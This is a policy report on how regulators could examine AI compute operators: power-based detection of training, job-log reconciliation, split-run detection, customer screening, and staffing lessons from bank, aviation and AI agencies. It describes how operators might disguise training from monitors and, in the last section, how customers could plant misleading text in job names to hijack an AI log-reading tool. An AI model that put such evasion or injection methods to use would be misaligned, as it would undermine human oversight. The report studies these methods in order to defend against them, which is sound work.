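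A chip's utilization counter often records only the share of time the chip was running something, so it can read 100 percent while the chip mostly waits for data. To estimate the size of a training run, an examiner needs the share of the chip's top speed that went into the model's arithmetic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts this share at between below 1 percent and around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Chips also repeat some calculations to avoid storing the results, so they may perform more operations than the model requires.

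Electricity is a useful check because a supervisor can put its own meter on the cable. However, the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the precision of the numbers, the amount of data it moves, its clock speed and even the temperature of the room. Baker and colleagues therefore describe three ways to compare an operator's declared work with physical measurements:

- Count the hours that chips were active, and compare them with the hours the declared work would take if it ran efficiently.
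- Estimate the total number of operations from power and other readings, and compare it with the declared number.
- Check that the pattern of power use over time matches the kind of work the operator declared.

The first method is probably the most practical, since operators already bill by the hour for each chip. The third has produced the most promising experiments. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A statistical model learned the pattern of permitted work (idling and answering users' requests) and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

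The method needs an accurate recording of permitted work to learn from. If the recording left out some kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which an examiner would notice. If the operator had secretly run training during the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training. An examiner can run a known training job to see whether the monitor reacts, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every kind of tampering. The supervisor would therefore have to send someone to oversee the original recording.

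A single meter for the whole building would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. Chips in a training run alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used this rhythm to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take a reading at least twice a second, so a utility's billing meter, which typically records a total every 15 minutes, would be too slow.

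Most attempts to disguise the rhythm failed. The most effective one escaped detection for a full day in 13 percent of runs, but in a small test it increased the compute needed for training by 93 percent. These results come from simulated power data, so detection might be harder in a real building. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector. Even a correct detection shows only that someone is training a model, not whose model it is or how large it is.

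A cluster examination therefore needs someone who knows data center hardware and networks, an engineer who can interpret power readings, and someone with enough experience training models to judge whether a claimed utilization is realistic.

### Job records and split jobs

A scheduler normally records which account submitted each job, when the job started and ended, and which machines it used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a fuller log for AI companies. Each entry would also give the type of chip and, depending on the work, the model, code or data involved. A research job's entry would point to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it.

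An examiner would have to test whether a log is complete before relying on it. The examiner could extract the records from the live system instead of accepting a spreadsheet, look for missing job numbers, and submit a small test job to see whether it appears in the log with the right number of chip-hours. Bank examiners do something similar when they follow a single loan through a bank's systems.

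The examiner would then add up chip-hours by customer instead of by job. Laws on advanced AI often apply only above a certain amount of training compute, such as 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. A customer could split a run of that size equally among 20 accounts, and each would appear to have used only 5 × 10^24 operations.

Related accounts may share a payment method, storage area or code, or one may start work whenever another stops. The best evidence is probably a shared checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a partly trained model. A long training run has to carry its progress from one job to the next, so if one account's job starts from another account's checkpoint, the two are probably part of the same run. Other links are weaker evidence, because honest developers also run thousands of small, related jobs to compare settings.

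Examiners could confirm that a declared job took place by repeating part of it. They would load a checkpoint, run the next stretch of training on the same data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests doing this in a data center that both sides trust. The method is powerful, but it is intrusive because it requires the customer's model, code and data.

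Large customers often rent whole servers and run their own schedulers, so the operator knows how many machines it leased and for how long, but not what jobs ran on them. Examiners would have to get job records from the customer or rely on the lease, network traffic and power readings. A supervisor with authority only over operators could therefore know less about these customers than about smaller ones, even though large customers are more important to examine.

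Reading these records takes a software engineer who has run large clusters and a data analyst who can find connections between accounts. Bank fraud teams have analysts who can do this, though they usually look for links between payments instead of computing jobs.

### Owners, resellers and restricted parties

Customer screening is the task closest to existing bank examinations. In an anti-money-laundering examination, examiners review the bank's risk assessment, controls, staff training and internal audits, then test a sample of customer files and transactions. A compute examiner could follow almost the same plan.

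A customer's file should contain the customer's registration documents, the names of its beneficial owners, its stated purpose for renting chips, the source of its payments and the operator's reasons for accepting it. The examiner would check the owners against an independent company register and compare the stated purpose with the chips the customer used. A small firm that said it was building a photo-search tool and then rented 20,000 connected chips would need to explain why.

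Ownership rules leave gaps that an examiner has to know about. US rules have generally required banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company that opens an account. US sanctions apply to a company if sanctioned people together own 50 percent or more of it. If three sanctioned people each owned 20 percent, the sanctions would apply, but a check for owners of at least 25 percent would find none of them.

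Operators also use software to compare names with restricted-party lists, which are government lists of people and companies that sellers may not serve or may serve only with a licence. The software produces false matches for common names and can miss a name with a different spelling. Examiners can test it by entering altered versions of listed names, and they can review how staff dealt with past alerts. A high rate of dismissed alerts may mean that the staff are careless, or only that the software is too sensitive.

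An operator that sells computing time in bulk to a reseller may not know who the reseller's customers are. An examiner would ask for the reseller's customer list and check that those customers' use adds up to the amount the reseller bought. This works only if the operator's contract, or the law, gives the supervisor access to the reseller's records. A customer could also buy from several operators, none of which would see the total. A supervisor that examined all of them could combine their records to find it.

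A random sample of customer files can reveal careless screening but will probably miss a single dangerous customer. Suppose an operator has 5,000 customers and 2 percent of their files have serious faults. A random sample of 150 files has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty file. If only one customer is dangerous, the same sample has a 3 percent chance of including that customer's file. Examiners would do better to read the files of all the largest customers and sample the rest.

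Examinations of customer screening need people who have investigated money laundering or sanctions evasion, preferably including some who can read foreign company registers. These examiners would also need a technical colleague's help to judge whether a customer's use of chips fits its stated purpose.

### Reconciling one month's records

The following example uses invented figures to show how the three tasks fit together. An operator has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40 percent utilization:

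100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^24) ≈ 29 days

The whole cluster would therefore need about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. It would need 58 days at 20 percent utilization and 19 days at 60 percent.

Now suppose that an examiner collects these records for a 30-day month:

| Record | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inventory: 100,000 chips for 720 hours | 72 million chip-hours available |
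| Scheduler: customers' jobs | 55 million chip-hours |
| Scheduler: operator's own jobs | 5 million chip-hours |
| Scheduler: idle or under repair | 12 million chip-hours |
| Invoices to customers | 55 million chip-hours |
| Electricity meter | 68.25 million kilowatt-hours |

The scheduler's records add up to the inventory, and the invoices match the customers' jobs, but this agreement proves little because the operator produced all of these records. The meter provides a more independent check.

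Kimpson and colleagues assume in their simulations that a chip's board draws a constant 250 watts plus up to 850 watts for its work. Power dips during part of each training cycle, so 1 kilowatt is a reasonable average for a working chip, and 0.25 kilowatts will do for an idle one. The expected use is:

60 million × 1 kW + 12 million × 0.25 kW = 63 million kilowatt-hours

The meter recorded 5.25 million kilowatt-hours more than the chips' listed use would explain. If a chip listed as idle was working, it used 0.75 kilowatt-hours more each hour than an idle chip would, so about 7 million "idle" chip-hours would explain the gap. At 40 percent utilization, a chip performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the operator could have hidden a training run of about 10^25 operations in those hours.

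The gap could also have an innocent explanation. If working chips drew 1.09 kilowatts instead of the assumed 1, the whole gap would disappear. A hot month would increase the power used for cooling, and engineers might have been testing new machines outside the scheduler. The examiner would need to measure a few racks while they did known work, then find out when and where the extra power was used. A wrong assumption about the chips' power draw would produce a gap across the whole building, but extra power in racks listed as idle would be much more suspicious.

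Differences between the other records can also have innocent explanations. Invoices may cover more chip time than job records because customers pay for chips they reserve but don't use. Job records may cover more than invoices because the operator gave researchers free time, or because someone used the chips without appearing as a customer.

The examiner could also test an individual customer's account of its work by the first of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe. Suppose one customer used 45 million of the month's chip-hours and declared a single training run of 5 × 10^25 operations:

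chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × utilization)

5 × 10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.40) ≈ 34.7 million

About 10 million chip-hours remain unexplained. Either the customer used them for something else, or its run achieved a utilization of only 31 percent. Examiners who assume too little efficiency leave room for hidden work, but if they assume too much, honest customers with poor software cannot account for all their chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the efficiency that the verifier assumes, which would require the supervisor to employ people who can improve training software as well as inspect it.

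Interviews, which bank examiners already know how to conduct, can help explain a gap. A large hidden run would probably involve engineers, technicians and managers, and examiners could question them separately about what particular racks were doing on a particular date.

Even a good reconciliation would leave some error. Dean and Larsen estimate that an audit with extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent when a company is under strong pressure to cheat. In this example, 6 percent of the available chip-hours would be enough for about 6 × 10^24 operations a month, or more than 10^25 in two months. Whether that is acceptable depends on how small a run the supervisor needs to find.

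### Runs below the size threshold

Important models may now need much less than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

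backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Both points are reasonable. Examiners could still find the largest runs by their size, but they could no longer assume that smaller ones were unimportant.

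The cluster in the example could perform 10^25 operations in about three days, and 10,000 of its chips could do so in 29 days. The 7 million chip-hours in the electricity gap would be enough for such a run. A 9 percent mistake about how much power a working chip draws could therefore hide a run that the lower threshold was meant to catch, or make it look as if an honest operator had hidden one.

However, the lower threshold would not add much to the work of reading customer files. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so the cluster has room for at most ten such runs in a month and 126 in a year. A small team could examine every customer with a run that large. Measurement would be harder, because examiners would have to account for chip-hours much more precisely.

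Size would still help examiners decide which files to read first. They would then need other information, such as what the customer intended to build and how capable the finished model was. McCandlish also argues that rules should consider a model's actual capabilities. A company that only rents out chips may know nothing about those capabilities, so examiners would have to get this information from the customer.

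### What confidentiality would keep from examiners

Bank examiners can read a bank's loan files and account records because the law gives them broad access. A cloud operator's customers store trade secrets, private messages and valuable AI models on its machines. The operator often promises not to look at this data, and encryption may make it impossible to do so. Under the log proposed by Dean and Larsen, companies would not keep transcripts of a customer's exchanges with an AI model if they had agreed not to store that customer's data, so examiners would have no transcripts to review.

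American law also restricts what operators may hand over. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prevents companies that store data for the public from giving customers' content to the government without a warrant or other legal process. A law that created a compute supervisor would have to define which records its examiners could see. Account names, chip-hours and power readings would probably be easier to obtain than code or models, but even these can be sensitive, because a competitor could use them to work out when a rival had started a large training run.

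Examiners could avoid some objections by leaving the records where they are. Baker and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can read the logs of monitoring devices on site while the owner supervises. A data center's owner could also inspect a random sample of the devices to check that they collected nothing extra. For more sensitive checks, such as repeating part of a training run, both sides could use a secure cluster that revealed only whether the work matched what was declared. Many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have had little testing.

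Examiners may also be limited in what they can publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and had unusually broad access to the company's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment on much of the detail, as the public has to trust bank examiners whose reports are confidential.

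Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could choose to share those secrets because they belonged to it. A cloud operator could give evaluators similar access to its own records, but it has no right to share its customers' secrets.

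### The Federal Reserve's visit to Amazon

The closest American precedent for such examinations is the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which lets federal agencies examine an outside company's work for a bank as though the bank did it on its own premises. The power covers only the work done for banks. An examiner could use it to check how a cloud provider protects bank records, but not to ask which AI models its other customers were training.

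Supervisors had examined companies that processed data for banks long before they began examining the largest cloud providers. In April 2019, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. Central Banking's *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers* describes the visit as the first formal examination of a cloud provider.

The examiners focused on the resilience of Amazon's systems and its backups. They could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops with an employee present but could not take anything away, according to The Daily Beast's *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report. When officials later asked for more documents, Amazon objected and asked how the regulator would store and use its data, who would have access and for how long, Banking Dive reported.

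Amazon's questions were reasonable, since a regulator's copy of its security records would be valuable to a hacker. But the restrictions would make the reconciliation described above very difficult. An examiner who can only read selected documents on the company's own computer can't extract a complete job log, run calculations on it or compare it later with another operator's records. A compute supervisor would need to settle the terms of access in law or in the operator's licence before the first visit.

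The examination also missed a serious breach that happened at around the same time. A former Amazon employee stole the data of millions of Capital One customers and applicants, which the bank stored in Amazon's cloud. The examiners who visited Amazon also supervised Capital One but apparently did not know about the theft, according to American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*. The Federal Reserve learned of it a few days before prosecutors charged the hacker.

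This is weak evidence that the examiners did poor work. They had gone to look at resilience and backups, and the hacker got in through a misconfigured firewall on Capital One's side. But the case shows the risk of examining an operator without looking at how its customers use the service. The OCC used its authority over Capital One to fine the bank $80 million in 2020. A compute supervisor might have no such authority over an AI developer that rents chips.

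In 2019, two congresswomen cited the Amazon visit when they argued that enforcement was insufficient, CFO Dive reported. They asked regulators to consider treating the three largest cloud providers as systemically important to the financial system, which would bring closer supervision. That November, the Federal Reserve was still considering whether to begin examining data storage companies, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs*. So the April visit had not yet led to routine examinations. Arthur Lindo, a Federal Reserve official, later said that more examinations were coming and that the central bank was hiring people specifically for them, Central Banking reported.

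Bank supervisors who examine cloud providers need experts in security and backup systems. A compute supervisor would need them too, because a thief could steal a dangerous model from a poorly protected data center. It would also need people who can account for chip-hours and recognize a training run. Few people would have all of these skills, so the supervisor would need teams of examiners.

| Task | Skill required | Professions that have it |
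|---|---|---|
| Count chips and trace network connections | Knowledge of AI servers, racks and high-speed networks | Data center technicians, network engineers |
| Estimate utilization and the size of a run | Experience of training large models | Machine learning engineers, supercomputing specialists |
| Interpret power readings | Electrical measurement and signal analysis | Electrical engineers, signal-processing specialists |
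| Test whether job records are complete | Knowledge of schedulers and their databases | Cluster administrators, technology auditors |
| Link accounts and split jobs | Analysis of large sets of records | Fraud analysts, data scientists |
| Trace owners and check resellers | Knowledge of company registers, sanctions and export rules | Anti-money-laundering examiners, sanctions investigators, export-control officers |
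| Reconcile jobs, electricity and invoices | Comparison of independent records | Forensic accountants, energy auditors |
| Check the security of models and of examiners' own evidence | Knowledge of access controls, encryption and tampering | Security engineers, digital forensics specialists |
| Interview staff and decide on findings | Questioning, judgment and clear writing | Commissioned bank examiners, nuclear safeguards inspectors |

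## Recruiting people who can examine compute operators

A compute supervisor would have to recruit from two labor markets. Forensic accountants, fraud analysts and sanctions investigators already work for public agencies at ordinary government salaries. Cluster administrators and engineers who have trained large AI models mostly work for cloud companies, chipmakers and AI developers, some of which the supervisor would examine. Those companies can outbid any government, but some public bodies have hired such people.

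### What engineers earn

Median pay in the United States was $96,800 for systems administrators, $130,390 for network architects and $133,080 for software developers, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures published in 2025. A newly commissioned OCC examiner in Washington earns $120,641. A supervisor with the OCC's pay scale could therefore compete for typical workers in these professions.

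Few people have run a cluster of tens of thousands of chips. In 2025, Nvidia advertised base salaries of about $184,000 to $287,500 for senior engineers, and more at the next level up. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that technical workers at the top AI companies can easily get seven-figure pay packages.

The table compares these salaries with public ones, using exchange rates from autumn 2025.

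| Post | Annual salary | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialist on an EU contract | €53,400–€75,100 | $63,000–$89,000 |
| Technical staff, UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 | $88,000–$196,000 |
| Newly commissioned OCC examiner, Washington | $120,641 | $120,641 |
| OCC problem bank specialist, Washington | $135,550–$251,879 | $135,550–$251,879 |
| Senior engineer, Nvidia (base salary only) | $184,000–$287,500 | $184,000–$287,500 |

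The EU figures come from a pay scale that EU institutions share. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, lists a basic salary of €4,449 a month for a specialist with less than five years' experience. The European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) gives €6,257 for one with at least 17 years. These salaries are worth more than they appear because EU staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax. A junior specialist who moves from another country takes home about €4,334 a month, almost as much as the basic salary.

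Shares and bonuses widen the gap. Suppose an engineer earns a base salary of $250,000, a 15 percent bonus, and $600,000 in shares paid out equally over four years. The total is $437,500 a year, or $587,500 if the share price doubles. An engineer who resigns after two years gives up half the shares, so a public agency also has to compete with money the engineer already expects.

Candidates' shares are a second problem for a supervisor. The OCC makes new employees sell their bank securities, and a compute supervisor would need a similar rule for shares in operators. But several large AI companies have stayed private for years, and their employees can sell shares only when the company allows it, so some good candidates might be unable to comply by their first day.

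The supervisor would need few people from the top of this market. Counting chips, tracing cables and testing a scheduler's database are jobs for experienced technicians and administrators. It would have most trouble affording the few people who can judge whether a claimed training run is realistic, because AI developers want the same experience.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government has had the most success in hiring AI specialists. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in 2023, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Transformer, it employed about 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff.

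The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays specialists an allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. *Misuse Red Team*, an AISI job notice with a September 2026 deadline, lists pay of £145,000 at the highest level, of which £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is allowance. The allowance nearly doubles the specialist's pay without changing the grade. It also costs less than an equal raise in base salary, because the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base.

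The institute also needed permission to hire quickly. British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of an open competition, but top AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which enforces the rules on open competition, let AISI fill a small number of posts without holding one. It approved a class of jobs rather than each appointment, and set conditions that included technical and behavioral interviews. It raised the limit on posts after the institute showed that it met the conditions.

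Hiring at the AI Security Institute (AISI) still takes more than a week, and candidates for technical posts may go through six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders. According to its *Careers* page, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for these posts, but the usual security checks require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest clearance usually requires ten. A compute supervisor might find these residence requirements harder to work around, since its examiners would handle operators' secrets.

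Keeping senior people is a separate problem. The same page now describes Geoffrey Irving as the institute's former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. It lists no open technical posts.

AISI's success may also depend on work that a supervisor cannot offer. Its researchers get early access to new models and can publish what they find. An examiner of compute operators would spend much of the year reconciling confidential records and could publish almost nothing. Because the institute cannot punish companies, its staff can also expect a friendlier reception from them than an examiner would.

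### The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office is a closer precedent because it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. It has grown slowly, by a net of about three people a month. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) put its staff at about 85 in December 2024. The office had more than 125 by autumn 2025 and more than 140 by mid-2026.

Far fewer work on the most advanced models. The Commission told the European Parliament that the office's AI safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the number at 36 in late July, just before the office gained the power to fine developers of these models. A second unit handles regulation and compliance, and the two together had 71 people, according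 to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The Associated Press reported that 38 more people would join the European Commission's AI Office to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts in 2027, which may largely be the same positions. One of the ten technical specialties it lists is AI infrastructure, including accelerators and the systems that train and run models, which is close to the background a compute examiner would need.

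The terms are unlikely to attract many people from a cloud company. Contracts last one year, and the Commission can extend them to six years at most. An OCC examiner takes about six years to earn a commission, so a contract specialist on the same timetable would have to leave around the time they became fully qualified. Applicants had to respond by September 8, 2026, for posts that will open at various times in 2027 if the budget allows, so some could wait more than a year.

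Transformer found that the office had already lost candidates who took other jobs during delays in processing their applications. Applications for its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. The office can hire only EU citizens. At least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025.

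Pay explains only part of the difference between the two bodies. AISI also started with about twice as much money, could recruit from almost anywhere, and was allowed to skip steps that the Commission still requires.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models that companies submit voluntarily. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026 (Almeida, 2026, *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*). That would pay for 23 people at the OCC's cost per employee.

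The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, the Commerce Department dropped its plan to appoint Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and instead chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official (The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026)). Fall resigned three months later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). MeriTalk reported that NIST's director would run the center in the meantime.

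NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the center's new name, shows that none of the center's six teams was hiring at the end of September. Employees must be American citizens and work in person, although one of the two offices is in San Francisco, where many likely recruits live. A specialist choosing between the center and a private-sector job would have good reason to wonder who would be running it a year later.

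Security clearance can delay hiring further. In September, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A compute supervisor could let recruits begin with unclassified work, such as examining invoices and customer files, but an engineer with another offer might take it before even that work began.

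### Enforcing the rule on remote access to chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, must already find out who is using AI chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, extended the controls to computing power that foreign customers rent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips need a licence if they go into data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

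To enforce the first part, BIS has to find out who rents chips in buildings it does not control, often abroad. In July it had 25 enforcement officials overseas to cover every kind of controlled product. Kessler (2026), the head of the bureau, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that enforcement staff had more cases than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

The administration asked Congress for this increase in the enforcement unit:

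| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Kessler made the request four months before the rule appeared, so the request may not cover all the new work. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS may therefore have had little chance to match the rule's demands to the staff available.

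More money would not solve the staffing problem at once. The GAO found that the whole bureau grew from 403 funded positions to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024, a gain of 182. The bureau now wants to add 370 positions to one unit in one year. The GAO recommended long-term workforce planning, and the Commerce Department agreed. The bureau's total budget would nearly double, from $235 million to $450 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

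The request also includes $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, or about $308,000 each. They would assess products and licence applications rather than inspect clusters, but a compute supervisor would want similar people. If Congress created such a supervisor, it would have to decide whether to build on BIS's staff or compete with BIS for recruits.

### Paying more, borrowing staff and pairing them

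Exempting a compute supervisor from the General Schedule, as Congress did for bank supervisors, would probably help recruitment more than any other change. A pay scale like the OCC's would match many engineers' base salaries, though not their stock compensation. It might also draw engineers away from BIS and NIST, leaving the government with no more expertise than before.

A British-style allowance would cost less because the supervisor could pay it only to staff with scarce skills, but it might create large pay gaps within a team. A commissioned examiner who leads the team and is responsible for its findings could reasonably resent earning half as much as its cluster engineer.

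Secondments, in which a person works for the supervisor but keeps a job elsewhere, avoid part of the pay problem. EU bodies use them widely. Under its published rates, AMLA pays seconded national experts about €181 a day, plus up to €1,019 a month for those who come from far away, while their home employer continues to pay their salary. In the United States, federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and national laboratories for two years, extendable by two more.

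The national laboratories are an especially good source of examiners. They run some of the world's largest supercomputers, and one of them, Lawrence Livermore, created Slurm, a scheduler that many AI clusters use. Their staff know the technology and don't owe their careers to a compute operator. But the laboratories need these people too, and someone on a two-year secondment would leave soon after learning how to examine.

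Engineers borrowed from operators would have more current knowledge but a much greater conflict of interest. SEC reviewers who had worked at large accounting firms flagged fewer errors in their old firms' work, even though they no longer worked there. An engineer who expects to return to an operator in a year should not examine it, and perhaps should not examine its competitors, which would have good reason to fear that the engineer would take their secrets back.

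A new supervisor would do best to hire mid-career engineers and pair them with career examiners, so that neither has to spend six years learning the other's profession. The engineer would decide how to test a job log and what the results meant. The examiner would plan the visit, question managers, write up the findings and check that the operator fixed any problems.

Pairing an examiner with an engineer works only if the examiner understands enough to notice a weak technical argument. Otherwise the engineer's opinion goes unchecked. The supervisor would also need senior posts for engineers who do not want to manage people, or the best of those engineers would leave after a few years.

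### Contractors and outside auditors

Contractors can start sooner, and the agency can pay them market rates without changing its own pay scale. Bank supervisors already buy a lot of outside help. The OCC expected to spend $43 million on advisory services in fiscal 2026 and $67 million on other services from outside the government, together about 9 percent of its budget.

Contracting works well for defined tasks, such as installing power meters or building a database for job records. It works less well for judging an operator, because a firm that knows large clusters probably has operators as clients. The contractor's staff also take what they learned with them when the contract ends. And federal rules require government employees to make decisions such as issuing a finding or revoking a licence, so the agency still needs people who can understand the contractor's report.

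A supervisor could instead license private auditors and require each operator to hire one. That would move much of the payroll off the public budget. It would also create a stronger version of the conflict of interest that critics see in fee-funded bank supervision, because an operator can replace an auditor far more easily than a bank can replace the OCC.

Good evidence suggests that a supervisor can reduce this conflict. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Ordinarily, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely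 report that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, and a pollution reading is easier to recheck than an estimate of how many operations a cluster performed. Still, a compute supervisor could copy all the changes together. The greater obstacle is a shortage of auditors. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the AI Office's small unit. Auditing a cluster takes somewhat different skills from evaluating a model, but the two kinds of auditor would often come from the same companies. Licensing auditors would not by itself increase their number.

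### When the manufacturer's employees do the checking

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees check designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries. When the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 people in this program, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

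The 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA engineers did not understand the change or its importance. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

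A House committee's investigation published in 2020 found evidence of pressure on Boeing's certification staff. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents reported potential undue pressure. Apart from the staff's divided loyalty, the FAA knew too little about the software to see that it should have reviewed that part of the design itself instead of leaving it to Boeing.

Defenders of delegation have a strong argument about scale. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA and its predecessors had relied on private experts for decades, during which flying had become far safer. Boeing's engineers knew its aircraft better than any visiting official could. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that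 the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue.

Defenders can also plausibly argue that FAA engineers might have made the same mistake if they had done all the checking, since Boeing had not fully described the software to them. But an FAA engineer who had to test the software personally would have had a better chance of discovering what it could do.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over which employees could do the work and prohibited interference with them. The agency had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing them for some aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA will be able to see whether Boeing's staff find fewer faults than its own inspectors, much as researchers could compare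 state and federal bank examiners who took turns.

A compute supervisor could safely delegate work to an operator if examiners can easily repeat it. For example, the operator's staff could count the chips, and examiners could recount a few racks. The supervisor should not delegate the choice of what to test, because the operator knows best where a hidden job would be hardest to find. The supervisor would also need at least a few people who can do each delegated task, or it would not know when the operator had changed something important.

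### AI tools that read logs

AI systems can already write database queries, compare records and summarize documents, so they could do much of an analyst's work on scheduler logs. Their main advantage is that they could compare every account with every other, whereas a person might follow up a sample. This would help most in finding training runs split across accounts.

Examiners could test a tool by adding invented split runs to a copy of a real log and counting how many the tool finds. They would also need to know how many honest customers it flags. If it flagged 1 percent of an operator's 5,000 customers, examiners would have 50 cases to check, which is manageable. At 10 percent they would have 500, and the tool might create more work than it saved.

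The tools also bring risks. Customers name their own jobs and files, so one could insert text designed to mislead an AI system that reads the log. NIST's agent security team studies this kind of attack, which it calls agent hijacking. The supervisor might also have to use a model from a company whose clusters it examines. It could reduce both risks by running two models from different developers on its own machines and having a person check a sample of the accounts that neither model flagged.

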